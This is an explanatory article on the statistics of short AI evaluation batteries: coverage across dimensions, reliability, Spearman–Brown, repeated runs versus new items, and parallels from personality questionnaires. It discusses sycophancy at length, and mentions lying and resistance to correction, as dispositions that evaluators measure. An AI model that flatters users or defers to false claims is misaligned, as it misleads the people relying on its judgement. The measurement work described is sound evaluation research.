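# Coverage and reliability in short AI evaluation batteries

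## What a short evaluation battery is and what it tries to measure

An AI evaluation battery is a set of questions or staged situations that an evaluator puts to an AI model to find out how it behaves. A short battery covers many behaviours with only a few questions for each. Every question requires a call to the model, and often a second call to another model that scores the answer. Evaluators build short batteries to limit these calls while still covering the many behaviours worth knowing about, such as lying, flattery, carelessness with other people's data and resistance to correction. With a thousand questions, an evaluator can ask fifty about each of twenty behaviours, or five about each of two hundred. The second option leaves fewer behaviours untested, but bases each score on less evidence. Psychologists met the same trade-off in questionnaires for people, and AI evaluators have borrowed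 much of their vocabulary.

### The parts of a battery

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users might write a message in which a user pastes in a clumsy poem and asks whether it is good enough to send to a magazine. She sends the message to the model and scores the reply 1 if it praises the poem more than it deserves and 0 if it does not. The message and its scoring rule together are an *item*, also called a *probe* in AI batteries. The *judge* is the person or second language model that scores the reply. A *dimension* is a behaviour that gets its own score. Here the dimension is flattery, and its score is the share of items on which the model flattered. A *battery* is a set of items covering several dimensions, and the *budget* is the total number of model calls the evaluator can make, or the total amount she can spend on them.

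Flattery is also a *disposition*, a tendency to behave in a certain way across a range of situations. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, call such tendencies propensities and point out that too much or too little of one can cause failure, whereas extra ability does no harm. Their example is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option is worth the most on average ($15, against $10 and $5), so a reckless chooser and an over-cautious one both miss it. Similarly, a model that found fault with every poem would score zero for flattery and still be a poor critic.

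In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) released 8,376 items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion, conformity and the need for power, with ten contexts for each propensity. That is about 300 items per propensity, and running every item once on one model takes 8,376 calls. An evaluator with 280 calls could run one item per context for each propensity. Petri, an open-source tool for automated audits from the AI company Anthropic, launched with 111 scenarios and 36 scoring dimensions.

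### Two kinds of coverage

*Coverage across dimensions* is the number of distinct behaviours a battery scores. *Coverage within a dimension* is how fully the items for one behaviour sample the range of situations in which it appears. A battery with two hundred dimensions and one item for each has wide coverage across dimensions and almost none within them.

Sycophancy, the usual term in AI for flattering users and deferring to them, shows how many behaviours one dimension can cover. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours into eight kinds. A model may defer to a checkable claim, an opinion, the user's abilities and character, or the user's feelings, and may do so openly or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. The papers covered these kinds very unevenly. Forty-four dealt with open deference on a checkable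 claim, as when a user insists on a wrong answer and the model gives in, while only one dealt with implicit deference to the user's competence.

Suppose an evaluator has five calls to test for flattery and uses them to ask for an opinion on a clumsy poem, haiku, limerick, sonnet and song lyric. A model will probably treat all five the same way, either gushing over them or judging them frankly, so the items have a high *inter-item correlation*, meaning that models' results on one item closely track their results on another. All five items belong to only one of the eight kinds, open praise of the user and the user's work, even though they look excellent by the standard of correlation. The score doesn't show what the model does when a user disputes a correct sum, wants a verdict on a quarrel with his sister or builds a question on a false premise. Five items that each covered a different situation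 would agree less with one another but would sample far more of the disposition.

Choosing items because they correlate highly makes a scale more consistent but narrows its content, a problem test designers have long called the attenuation paradox. Steger, Jankowsky and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* that in extreme cases the scale loses whole parts of what it was supposed to measure, and they advise designers to look for moderate correlations. *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* describes a related conflict in medicine, where measuring a trait precisely favours items that correlate highly, but predicting an outcome favours items that do not.

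The choice of situations seems to matter for language models too. Ye and colleagues compare two sycophancy benchmarks. SycEval, which tests whether a model gives way when a user rebuts it on a matter of fact, ranks Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in open-ended personal advice, ranks Gemini as the least sycophantic. This reversal is weak evidence by itself, because a rank also depends on which other models were tested. Syco-bench is better evidence because the same models take all four of its tests: whether the model sides with the user against a friend, whether it shifts its position to match the user's, whether it favours an idea more when the idea is the user's own, and whether it plays along with delusions. Models differ substantially within each test, but their scores on different tests are generally only weakly related.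 Its makers say the tests may capture fairly independent aspects of sycophancy, or some of them may not capture sycophancy well. In either case, five items from one test would tell an evaluator little about how a model would do on the other three.

### Reliability, validity and the error of one score

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between test-takers' scores that reflects real differences on the dimension and not error. For a set of models,

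reliability = variance of the models' true levels ÷ (variance of their true levels + variance of the error)

Reliability runs from 0, where the ranking is pure noise, to 1, where it is free of error. A reliable score can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high. *Validity*, a separate property, is whether the score measures what the evaluator says it does. According to the same chapter, a benchmark's items may be almost perfectly consistent with one another because they all reflect whether a model saw the answers in training.

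In a sycophancy test, a model that endorses a user's false claim may be deferring to the user or may simply lack the correct information. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore analyses only cases in which the model has been shown to answer correctly when the prompt is neutral. Experts also disagree about what counts as sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but they were divided over whether the term covers softened criticism or a reassuring tone. Even if a battery could measure softened criticism with perfect reliability, some of those experts would consider it a measure of tact rather than sycophancy.

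Reliability also differs from the *standard error* of one model's score, which is how far that score would typically stray from the model's true level if the evaluator repeated the test. The standard error is in points on the scale and concerns one model at a time. Reliability sets the same error against the differences between models. A formula from classical test theory connects them:

standard error = standard deviation of the models' scores × √(1 − reliability)

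Stanford AIMS Lab works through a case in which the scores have a standard deviation of 5 points and the reliability is 0.90. The standard error is then about 1.58 points, and a 95% interval around any model's score extends about 3.2 points to either side. If the same test is given to a more uniform group of models, with the same standard error but a standard deviation of only 2 points, the reliability falls to about 0.38. Each score is as precise as before and can still show that a model flatters in about 20% of cases rather than 40%. But the differences between these models' scores are mostly noise, so the test is a poor way to rank them.

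Psychologists know this effect well from laboratory tasks. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they are slower when the word names a different colour. According to Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, one large replication project reproduced this slowing in every attempt. Yet the test–retest reliability of individual people's Stroop scores is often low, according to *Reliability and statistical power*. Hedge and colleagues explain that both can be true because experimenters want an effect that everybody shows to much the same degree, and when people hardly differ, even a modest error is large compared with the differences between them.

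*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) observes that current frontier models are often similar, whereas the tasks, and the software scaffolds that connect a model to its tools, vary a great deal. It concludes that evaluators must re-estimate reliability as the set of models changes. A reliability of 0.90 from a mixed group of old and new models is therefore little evidence of how well a battery can rank this year's best three. Estimates from few models can also be too imprecise to use. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) computed a reliability coefficient of 0.251 for a composite of four safety benchmarks, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, so the composite might rank models well or not at all.

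### What a score should generalise to

What counts as error depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. Stanford AIMS Lab divides the variation in answers into four parts, which for flattery look like this:

score on one item = model's general level + item's general pull + model's particular reaction to that item + chance on that run

Some poems draw excessive praise from every model. This raises all the scores on the item together and does not change the ranking, provided that every model takes the same items. Chance produces *run-to-run variance*, the differences between a model's answers when it gets the same item again. A model's particular reaction to an item produces *item-specific variance*, the differences between models on one item that recur on a retest but are not shared by the dimension's other items. A model that is frank about business plans and quarrels but overpraises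 verse every time would add to item-specific variance. If all five items were about verse, that quirk would affect all of them, and an index of agreement between items would count it as part of the model's general level.

Item-specific variance is error only when the items stand for a wider range of situations. Suppose a company will release a chatbot only if it declines twelve particular requests, and cares about nothing else. The choice of items then causes no error, because the model's particular reaction to each request is part of what the company wants to know. Run-to-run variance and mistakes by the judge are still sources of error. If the requests were instead meant to represent others, another evaluator would have written different ones and arrived at a different score, so the selection would also be a source of error.

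For tests of ability, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark. Generalized accuracy is its performance across the broader universe of similar questions. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the work, shows wider uncertainty intervals for generalized accuracy because they account for the selection of the questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

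Suppose model A flatters on two items out of ten, model B flatters on the same two and three more, and each model gives the same results every time the test is repeated. B certainly flatters more than A on these ten items, but the evidence that it flatters more in general rests on only three of them. If the two models were equally prone to flattery overall, and each of those three items were equally likely to go either way, all three would point in the same direction one time in four. Repeating the same ten items would not change that figure, but adding new ones might.

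Evaluators who test dispositions nearly always want to draw conclusions beyond the items tested. They might use a model's response to a clumsy sonnet, for example, to judge whether it is inclined to flatter. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise current practice on this point because it often reduces behaviour to a single score that is sensitive to the mix of situations in the benchmark. Calling the items a sample is also a simplification, since there is no complete list of flattering situations to draw from. For their own items, they had a language model write choices between three options in high-risk settings such as financial advice and cybersecurity. A score on a selection of those items generalises most safely to other items produced the same way. More items from the same source would not show whether the score also holds for ordinary conversation, which is a question of validity.

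An evaluator with a fixed number of model calls needs to know how quickly the reliability of each score falls as those calls are spread over more dimensions. This depends heavily on the amount of item-specific variance. Psychologists have found a good deal of it in personality questionnaires, where people respond to single items in stable ways that the rest of the scale does not share. The evaluator also needs to know whether this is true of language models. Data with one run per item cannot settle the question, because a stable response to a particular item then looks the same as a chance one. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which models the scores of AI systems across items, judges and runs, therefore uses three runs.

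## How reliability changes when a fixed budget is spread over more dimensions

Reliability falls when an evaluator spreads the same calls over more dimensions, and a simple model of a single score shows by how much. It takes the four parts of an item score described above and sets apart the average over all models and items as a fifth term:

score = mean + model + item + model-by-item + run-to-run error

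Suppose models flatter on 30% of items on average. One model flatters 10 percentage points more often than average, and models flatter 20 points more often on a clumsy sonnet than on the average item. This model also flatters on that sonnet 15 points more often than those two effects predict, so its chance of doing so is 30 + 10 + 20 + 15 = 75%. On each run, the judge records 1 for flattery or 0 for none, and the difference between that result and 0.75 is the run-to-run error.

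Each term after the mean averages zero, and the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances (V_model, V_item, V_interaction and V_run) add. Stanford AIMS Lab shows that the sum is exact for items scored 0 or 1. For these items, V_run is the average of p(1 − p), where p is a model's chance of scoring 1 on an item. It is largest when p is near one half, and zero when each model always gives the same answer to the same item.

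### The error of one score and of a difference

A model's score on a dimension is its average over n items, each run r times. Every new item brings its own item term and its own interaction term, so averaging divides both variances by n. Chance enters afresh on each of the n × r runs:

error variance of one model's score = (V_item + V_interaction)/n + V_run/(n r)

The standard error is the square root of this variance. With one run per item and scores of 0 or 1, it reduces to √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the model's overall rate. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the same formula for benchmark scores. For a model that flatters 30% of the time, the standard error is about 10 percentage points with 20 items and about 23 points with 4.

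Comparisons between models are more precise if both models take the same items. Subtracting one score from the other removes the mean and the item terms, which are the same for both. The interaction stays, since one model's weakness for a certain sonnet is not the other's, and so does chance. Both models contribute these errors, which is why the variance doubles:

error variance of a difference = 2 × (V_interaction/n + V_run/(n r))

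Miller calls the reduction in error from testing two models on the same questions "free". By his formula, if the models' scores on individual questions have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing the scores by question halves the variance of the difference between their average scores.

For the flattery test, suppose that 0.09 of the variance of 0.21 (0.3 × 0.7) comes from differences between items that affect all models alike, and the other 0.12 from chance and the interaction between model and item. If two models each took a different set of 20 items, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(2 × 0.21/20), or about 14 points. If they took the same 20 items, it would be √(2 × 0.12/20), or about 11. *Ask Which, Not How Good* multiplies this second figure by 1.96 to get the smallest detectable difference at the 95% level, about 21 points. Reliable detection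 would require a larger difference, because a true difference of exactly 21 points would pass the test only about half the time.

### 240 calls divided four ways

Reliability compares the error with the real differences between models. If all models take the same items,

reliability = V_model / (V_model + V_interaction/n + V_run/(n r))

V_item is left out because it does not affect the ranking. If each model took its own random selection of items, V_item/n would have to be included.

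For a single item run once, reliability is V_model divided by the sum of V_model, V_interaction and V_run. This is also the inter-item correlation, because the only thing that a model's results on two different items have in common is its general level. Call the correlation ρ and set the sum of the three variances to 1. V_model is then ρ, and the other two together are 1 − ρ. For n items run once each,

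reliability = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n) = nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910, explains how a long test can be reliable even if its items are poor. In a simulation by Stanford AIMS Lab, a single graded response had a reliability of about 0.09. By the formula, a hundred responses of that quality would have a combined reliability of 0.91.

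The table shows four ways an evaluator could divide 240 calls per model, with each item run once. The reliabilities are for inter-item correlations of 0.15 and 0.40, chosen to illustrate weakly and fairly strongly related items. The last two columns use the variances from the flattery example and are in percentage points.

| Dimensions × items | Reliability, ρ = 0.15 | Reliability, ρ = 0.40 | Standard error of one score | Smallest detectable difference |
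|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 20 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 10 | 21 |
| 24 × 10 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 14 | 30 |
| 60 × 4 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 23 | 48 |
| 120 × 2 | 0.26 | 0.57 | 32 | 68 |

If the items correlate at 0.40, moving from 12 dimensions to 24 doubles the number of behaviours covered and lowers reliability only from 0.93 to 0.87. If they correlate at 0.15, the same change lowers reliability from 0.78 to 0.64. With two items per dimension, a model can score only 0, 50 or 100%, and the battery can separate two models only if one nearly always flatters and the other rarely does. The last two columns are rough guides for two or four items per dimension, because the normal approximation behind the factor of 1.96 is poor with so few items.

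Solving the formula for n gives the number of items per dimension needed to reach a target reliability. A reliability of 0.80 requires 23 items per dimension if the inter-item correlation is 0.15, but only 6 if it is 0.40. The 240 calls would therefore cover 10 dimensions at the lower correlation and 40 at the higher. An evaluator who doesn't know the correlation can't tell how many dimensions the budget will cover at that reliability.

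Like reliability, the correlation depends on how varied the tested models are. With the error variance of 0.12 used here, a correlation of 0.15 means that the models' true rates have a standard deviation of about 15 points, while 0.40 means about 28 points. *Ask Which, Not How Good* prefers the smallest detectable difference to reliability partly because it does not depend on V_model. Evaluators usually estimate V_model from a few dozen systems at most, but they estimate the error terms from thousands of separate scores. In that study's data, the interval around the smallest detectable difference was about 7% either side of the estimate, while the interval around the variance between systems exceeded 100%.

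### Correlations between short scales

Low reliability also distorts the relations between dimensions. An evaluator might want to know whether the models that flatter users are also the ones that hide their own mistakes. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they add nothing to the covariance of the scores but widen the spread of each. A correlation is the covariance divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

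observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

Suppose the four-item flattery scale has a reliability of 0.41 and the longer scale for hiding mistakes has a reliability of 0.90. Even if the two dispositions were perfectly correlated, the expected correlation between the scores would be only √(0.41 × 0.90) = 0.61. A true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.30. If some of the four sycophancy tests in Syco-bench are unreliable, this shrinkage could partly explain the weak relations between them.

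A wide battery is a poor tool for finding out which behaviours belong together, because low reliability shrinks the correlations between dimensions. A battery with 120 dimensions has 7,140 pairs to examine, but with two items per dimension and an inter-item correlation of 0.15, the expected observed correlation cannot exceed 0.26 for any pair. The behaviours would look nearly unrelated even if they were closely related. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects the shrinkage on average, but here it would also multiply the sampling error by nearly four. The correction also fails if the errors are related, for example because one judge scores both dimensions and favours a certain model's style.

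### New items or repeated runs

An evaluator can use twenty calls to run twenty different items once each, or to run fewer items several times each. Run-to-run error, V_run/(n r), is the same either way because it depends only on the total number of calls. The interaction term, V_interaction/n, shrinks only when items are added. So if new items take no effort to write, running each item once is the best use of a fixed number of calls.

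How much reliability is lost by repeating items depends on the interaction variance. With V_model = 0.15, V_interaction = 0.55 and V_run = 0.30, reliability is 0.78 for twenty items run once, 0.68 for ten items run twice, and 0.50 for four items run five times. Even unlimited runs of those four items would raise it only to 0.52, because repeating the same items doesn't reduce the interaction variance.

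Data on AI preferences follow this pattern. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) estimated the reliability of models' preference profiles elicited with several instruments. Five instruments with five repeats each gave a reliability of 0.348. Doubling the repeats raised the projected reliability to 0.378, while doubling the instruments raised it to 0.516. The instruments correspond to test items here, and the Spearman–Brown formula also gives 0.516 for doubling the length of a test with a reliability of 0.348. With five repeats per instrument, reaching a reliability of 0.80 would take 37.5 instruments.

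Ning, Li and Kong (2026), in *Agentic RAG Evaluation*, tested the trade-off directly. They compared two search strategies for AI systems that look up documents before answering, and spent about 34 million tokens (the units of text that models process) on each of three designs:

| Questions | Searches per question | Answers per search | Standard error, F1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 446 | 2 | 1 | 1.03 |
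| 298 | 3 | 1 | 1.18 |
| 174 | 2 | 5 | 1.54 |

F1 measures how closely an answer matches the correct one. The design with the most questions had a standard error 33% lower than that of the design with five answers per search, and 12.6% lower than that of the design with three searches. An equation of the same form as the one above, using variances from an earlier audit of 96 questions, gave values within 4.0% of all three measured errors. When the designs were compared by monetary cost, however, the statistical uncertainty was too large to show whether more questions or more answers was better at any search price. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing's *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also used the first extra calls for new items.

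Repeating items lowers reliability much less when chance accounts for more of the error. If V_model stays at 0.15 but V_interaction is 0.10 and V_run is 0.75, twenty items run once still have a reliability of 0.78, but four items run five times now reach 0.71. The inter-item correlation is 0.15 under both sets of variances, so an evaluator who has run each item only once cannot tell whether switching to four repeated items would lower reliability by 0.07 or 0.28.

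Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that for pairs of models of similar ability, chance variation in their answers usually outweighs the interaction between model and question. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the choice of questions typically contributed less than half as much standard error as chance did. On the 164 coding problems of HumanEval, with one answer per problem, a difference between two models had to be about 8 points to be significant. Averaging many answers per problem reduced this to 2–4 points. Under these conditions, an evaluator who has run out of items can gain a lot by repeating them. However, Wang's data all come from tests with correct answers, and models may react more idiosyncratically to items about dispositions.

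Miller advises against lowering the *temperature*, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, as a substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example, a model's chances of a correct answer are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over a set of true-or-false questions. The variance between questions is 1/12, and the variance due to chance is 1/6. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so the variance due to chance falls to zero, but the variance between questions rises to 1/4. The total variance for one run per question is unchanged, and repeats can no longer reduce any of it. Ning and colleagues saw a similar result in practice. Temperature zero reduced disagreement between repeated answers from 14.3% to 3.4%, but the standard error of the comparison went from 2.36 to 2.38 points.

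### When an item costs more than a run

Good items are rarely free. Someone has to write a believable situation, check that it tests the intended behaviour and agree on how to score it. Let c_item be the cost of producing an item and c_run the cost of running it once. With a budget B, the evaluator can afford n = B/(c_item + r c_run) items, and the error variance that affects a ranking becomes

(V_interaction + V_run/r) × (c_item + r c_run) / B

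Multiplying out leaves two terms that depend on r. One, r × V_interaction × c_run, grows with every repeat because the money could have gone into new items. The other, V_run × c_item / r, shrinks with every repeat. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at

r = √(V_run c_item / (V_interaction c_run))

With variances of 0.55 and 0.30, a second run per item is worthwhile only if an item costs more than about 3.7 times as much as a run. If an item costs 20 times as much, the formula gives 3.3 runs per item, and three is the best whole number. A budget equal to the cost of 460 runs would then cover either 20 items run three times each, with a reliability of 0.82, or 21 items run once each, with a reliability of 0.79.

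Writing costs also matter less as an evaluator tests more models. Each item is written once but must run on every model, so for ten models c_run in the formula is ten times as large. In the example just given, the best number of runs drops from three to one. A battery for many models should therefore have more items and fewer repeats than one for a single model.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derived the same kind of formula for a single model's score. Item difficulty does not cancel in a single model's score, so V_item is added to V_interaction under the root and the best number of runs is smaller. They gave 99 recent programming problems to 16 models, with two prompts and five runs per prompt. On average, a model's five runs on a problem all passed or all failed in 79.7% of cases. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by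 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model in the main analysis. Five runs per problem would have been best if a verified problem cost about 88 times as much as a run.

Those figures come from one benchmark at a low temperature of 0.3, and more randomness would make repeated runs more useful. The exact number of runs also matters less than the formula might suggest. According to Zhou and colleagues, if problems cost ten times the amount at which five runs is best, keeping to five would widen the interval by only 1.3%. If they cost a tenth of that amount, the interval would be 9% wider.

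Repeated runs make results look more precise than they are if an evaluator counts them as new items. Pooling the five runs of 99 problems as 495 independent results gave intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a conclusion about new problems. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were too close to separate.

### Repeats as a check on the error

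A few repeats can be worth running even if they barely make the score more accurate, because they show how much of the error is chance. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to divide a fixed budget. Suppose an evaluator plans five runs of every task but has the budget for little more than one. If a model would give the same result on all five, a single run per task already gives the exact average. But the evaluator cannot know this, so a valid confidence interval has to allow for the runs she has not seen.

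The method picks one run of every task at random, then a second run for a random subset of tasks, and counts how often the two runs disagree. When disagreements are rare, the unseen runs probably resemble the seen ones, so the interval can be narrower at the same confidence level. If all the runs of each task agree, the width of the best possible interval shrinks in proportion to 1/√M with one run for each of M tasks, and in proportion to 1/M when a fixed share of the tasks also have a second run.

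Cheng and colleagues tested the method on recorded results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, with 880 tasks and five runs of each. They used 1,100 calls, 880 for first runs and 220 for second runs, and compared the result with 1,100 random draws from all 4,400 recorded runs. The method's intervals were narrower in 15 of 16 model configurations, by a median of 30.6%. The squared error of the score was lower by a median of 87%. When the method skipped some tasks to allow more repeats of others, its intervals were about 30% wider than those from random draws.

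The gains do not carry over easily to short batteries. On artificial data in which all runs agreed and about a tenth of the tasks had a second run, the method's interval was 31% wider than the one from random draws with 128 tasks, but 34% narrower with 512. A dimension with twenty items is far below either number. The method's intervals were also usually wider for AI agents and for long series of attempts, and were narrower in only 6 of 144 agent conditions. Most importantly, the method estimates the average over a fixed grid of tasks and runs, so its intervals leave out the error from the choice of items.

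A short battery can still repeat a random subset of its items. With 240 calls, an evaluator could run 216 items once and 24 of them a second time. The pairs would give a rough estimate of V_run for the whole battery, but not for any one dimension. The evaluator would also have to check that the second answers were newly generated. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, 99.8% of the repeated judgements were at first identical copies from a cache, which made run-to-run variance look like zero.

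### Items that resemble one another

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that a new item shares nothing with the old ones except the model's general level. Five items that all ask the model to praise clumsy verse break this assumption, so they add less reliability than the formula predicts.

Miller measured how much shared passages increase the error of a single score. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage tends to miss several questions about it. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent, but 1.34, about three times as much, after allowing for the shared passages. Error variance is inversely proportional to the number of independent questions, so the 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. If every passage had the same number of questions, the same passages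 could never give more precision than about 1,100 independent questions, however many questions were added.

How much questions depend on each other varies between tests. MGSM puts 250 mathematics problems into ten languages, and by the same calculation its 2,500 questions gave about as much information as 700 independent ones. For RACE-H, another reading test, allowing for shared passages raised the standard error by only 10%. Part of this dependence comes from passages that are hard for every model, and that part cancels when two models are compared on the same questions. Only the part specific to a model, such as its trouble with a certain kind of passage, makes a ranking less reliable.

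Suppose that the flattery scale's interaction variance of 0.55 consists of 0.30 from kinds of situation, such as verse or business plans, and 0.25 from single items. If an evaluator writes twenty items, five for each of four kinds, the error variance is 0.30/4 for the kinds, plus 0.25/20 for the items and 0.30/20 for chance. Reliability is then 0.59, whereas Spearman–Brown with ρ = 0.15 predicts 0.78. Adding items of the same four kinds could never raise reliability above 0.67, but adding new kinds could.

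If all twenty items were about verse, they would correlate with one another at 0.45, because they would share both the model's general level of flattery and its reaction to verse. The Spearman–Brown formula then gives an excellent reliability of 0.94 for measuring flattery about verse. As a measure of flattery in general, the same items would have a reliability of 0.31.

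## Item-specific variance in measures of personality

Psychologists often give people the same questionnaire twice, which lets them distinguish a stable reaction to one item from a chance one. Their results show how large the interaction term can be in tests of disposition, at least for people.

A typical item is a statement such as "I plan trips carefully", and the person marks how well it describes her. People who plan trips carefully also tend to keep tidy desks and finish work on time, so her answer partly reflects a general orderliness. But some untidy people plan every trip to the minute, and they will agree with the statement again next month. Anyone can also misread a word or waver between two boxes. Compared with other people's answers to the same item,

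answer = part shared with the trait's other items + stable part specific to the item + passing error

These parts correspond to the model, model-by-item and run-to-run terms in the formula for AI scores.

### Separating the parts with two correlations

The correlation between different items answered on the same day estimates the shared part, as it does for AI items. When people answer the same item again two weeks later, only the passing error is new, so the retest correlation estimates the shared and specific parts together. Subtracting the inter-item correlation from the retest correlation leaves the specific part.

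Henry, Thielmann and colleagues (2022), in *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, had 416 people complete a 100-item questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. The HEXACO-100 measures six broad traits, or *domains*, and 25 narrower *facets* with four items each. The median facet had an internal consistency of 0.77. *Internal consistency* is the reliability that psychologists infer from the agreement among a scale's items on one occasion, usually with a coefficient called Cronbach's alpha. Working backwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, a four-item scale with an alpha of 0.77 has an average inter-item correlation of 0.77/(4 − 3 × 0.77), or 0.46. The median retest correlation of a single item was 0.65. The variance of a typical item therefore divides roughly as follows:

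| Part of the answer | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the facet's other items | from alpha | 0.46 |
| Stable but specific to the item | 0.65 − 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Passing error | 1 − 0.65 | 0.35 |

If a psychologist asked one of these items repeatedly until the momentary error averaged out, the average answer would measure the shared trait with a reliability of 0.46/0.65, or about 0.7. Asking four different items once each gives a reliability of 0.77.

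The division is only approximate, because it combines medians from different sets of correlations. It also predicts a retest correlation of 0.85 for a four-item facet, but the observed median was 0.81. Mood may explain the gap. A gloomy mood on the day of the test shifts all of a person's answers together, which raises the inter-item correlation, but the shift doesn't recur two weeks later. All three medians would fit if 0.42 of the variance were shared between items and lasting, 0.03 were shared only on the day of the test, 0.23 were specific to the item and 0.32 were error.

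Retest correlations also varied widely between items, from 0.39 for a statement about not pretending to like someone in order to get favours to 0.84 for one about finding philosophy boring to discuss. Henry and colleagues suggest that vaguer items leave people to imagine the details. A respondent might think of her boss on one day and a stranger on another, and answer differently. The statement about willingness to steal a million dollars if one could never be caught belongs to the same domain as the one about favours, but it is more specific, and its retest correlation was 0.79.

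### Why retest correlations predict validity better

Interest in item-specific variance grew out of a puzzle about the NEO inventories, a widely used family of personality questionnaires with 240 items, 30 facets and five domains. McCrae and Mõttus (2019) report in *What personality scales measure* that facets with higher retest correlations also did better on three signs of validity: their scores were more stable over years, they were more heritable, and different observers agreed on them more closely. Facets with higher internal consistency had no such advantage.

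McCrae (2015), in *A More Nuanced View of Reliability*, offered an explanation. The NEO facet for angry hostility has one item about bitterness and resentment and another about a quick temper. A person may feel resentful for weeks without losing her temper. If this pattern lasts, she will report it again on a retest, and her husband will probably notice it too. Retest correlations and agreement between observers therefore both include the variance specific to each item, while internal consistency treats it as error. A facet with varied items can have a low alpha and still measure real characteristics.

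The HEXACO facet Sincerity has an alpha of 0.83 and a retest correlation of 0.75, while Unconventionality has an alpha of 0.54 but a retest correlation of 0.78. In a separate sample of 2,863 students, self-ratings and acquaintance ratings correlated at 0.20 for Sincerity and 0.36 for Unconventionality. Across all 25 facets, Henry and colleagues found that agreement between the two ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with retest reliability and −0.07 with alpha.

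The contrast is less sharp than these two figures suggest. When Henry and colleagues calculated alpha from the same students who supplied the agreement data, its correlation with agreement rose to 0.52, although it fell to 0.24 once they controlled for retest reliability. The spread of answers may also explain part of the link between retest reliability and rater agreement. Across single items, the two correlated at 0.62, but both were higher for items on which people differed more. Spread correlated at 0.74 with retest reliability and 0.58 with agreement, and controlling for it would reduce the 0.62 to about 0.35. In a study of another questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2), retest correlations did not exceed alpha, perhaps because some students' personalities changed in the eight weeks between tests.

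Using agreement between observers as the yardstick also favours coefficients that count item-specific variance as reliable, because agreement on a whole score includes agreement about each item. Whether that variance should count depends on what the trait is. McCrae distinguishes a trait as the *intersection* of its parts (only what they have in common) from a trait as their *union* (everything in them added together). Adding up item scores treats extraversion as a union, while factor analysis, which looks for the common source of correlated answers, nearly always treats it as an intersection.

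With the variances in the table, a four-item facet has a reliability of 0.77 for the intersection of its items and 0.85 for their union. The 0.85 applies only if the four items are the whole trait. If the trait were the union of a hundred such parts, the four items would miss ninety-six of them, and the reliability would fall to about 0.78.

### Are the specific parts real?

A stable answer can still be inaccurate, since someone who misunderstands a word will probably misunderstand it again. McCrae and Mõttus describe a six-year study in which people's self-ratings correlated at about 0.80 over time, as did their spouses' ratings of them, but self and spouse correlated at only about 0.55. The difference of 0.25 reflects lasting biases in how each rater sees the person. By their estimate, such biases make up 39% of the variance of an average NEO facet scale and the person's real characteristics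 make up 42%, so the shared part of an answer includes bias as well as the trait.

To find out whether the specific part of an item reflects something about the person, psychologists compare ratings of that person by two raters. *Cross-rater agreement on common and specific variance of personality scales and items* (Mõttus, McCrae and colleagues, 2014) used data on 2,658 Estonians who rated themselves on 240 items and were each also rated by someone close to them, about half the time a spouse or partner. The two ratings of a single item correlated at 0.31 on average. The researchers then removed the part of each rating that the item's facet score could predict. What was left, the *residuals*, still correlated at 0.19 on average. The residual correlations were highest for items about concrete habits and tastes, such as loud music, scary films, ballet, paying debts promptly and planning trips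 carefully.

McCrae calls these narrow characteristics *nuances*. In *Personality characteristics below facets*, Mõttus, Sinick and colleagues (2019) repeated a 2017 study of German twins, using data from 6,287 people in six countries. They measured agreement between raters in 709 Czechs, stability in 1,336 Americans, and *heritability*, the share of the differences between people that is associated with genetic differences, in more than 4,000 twins from Australia, Canada, Denmark and Japan. This time they removed the influence of all 30 facets from each item. The table gives medians across the 240 items. The stability and heritability figures are based on self-ratings.

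| Property | German study, whole item | German study, residual | Replication, whole item | Replication, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| Stability (about 5 years; about 15 years) | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
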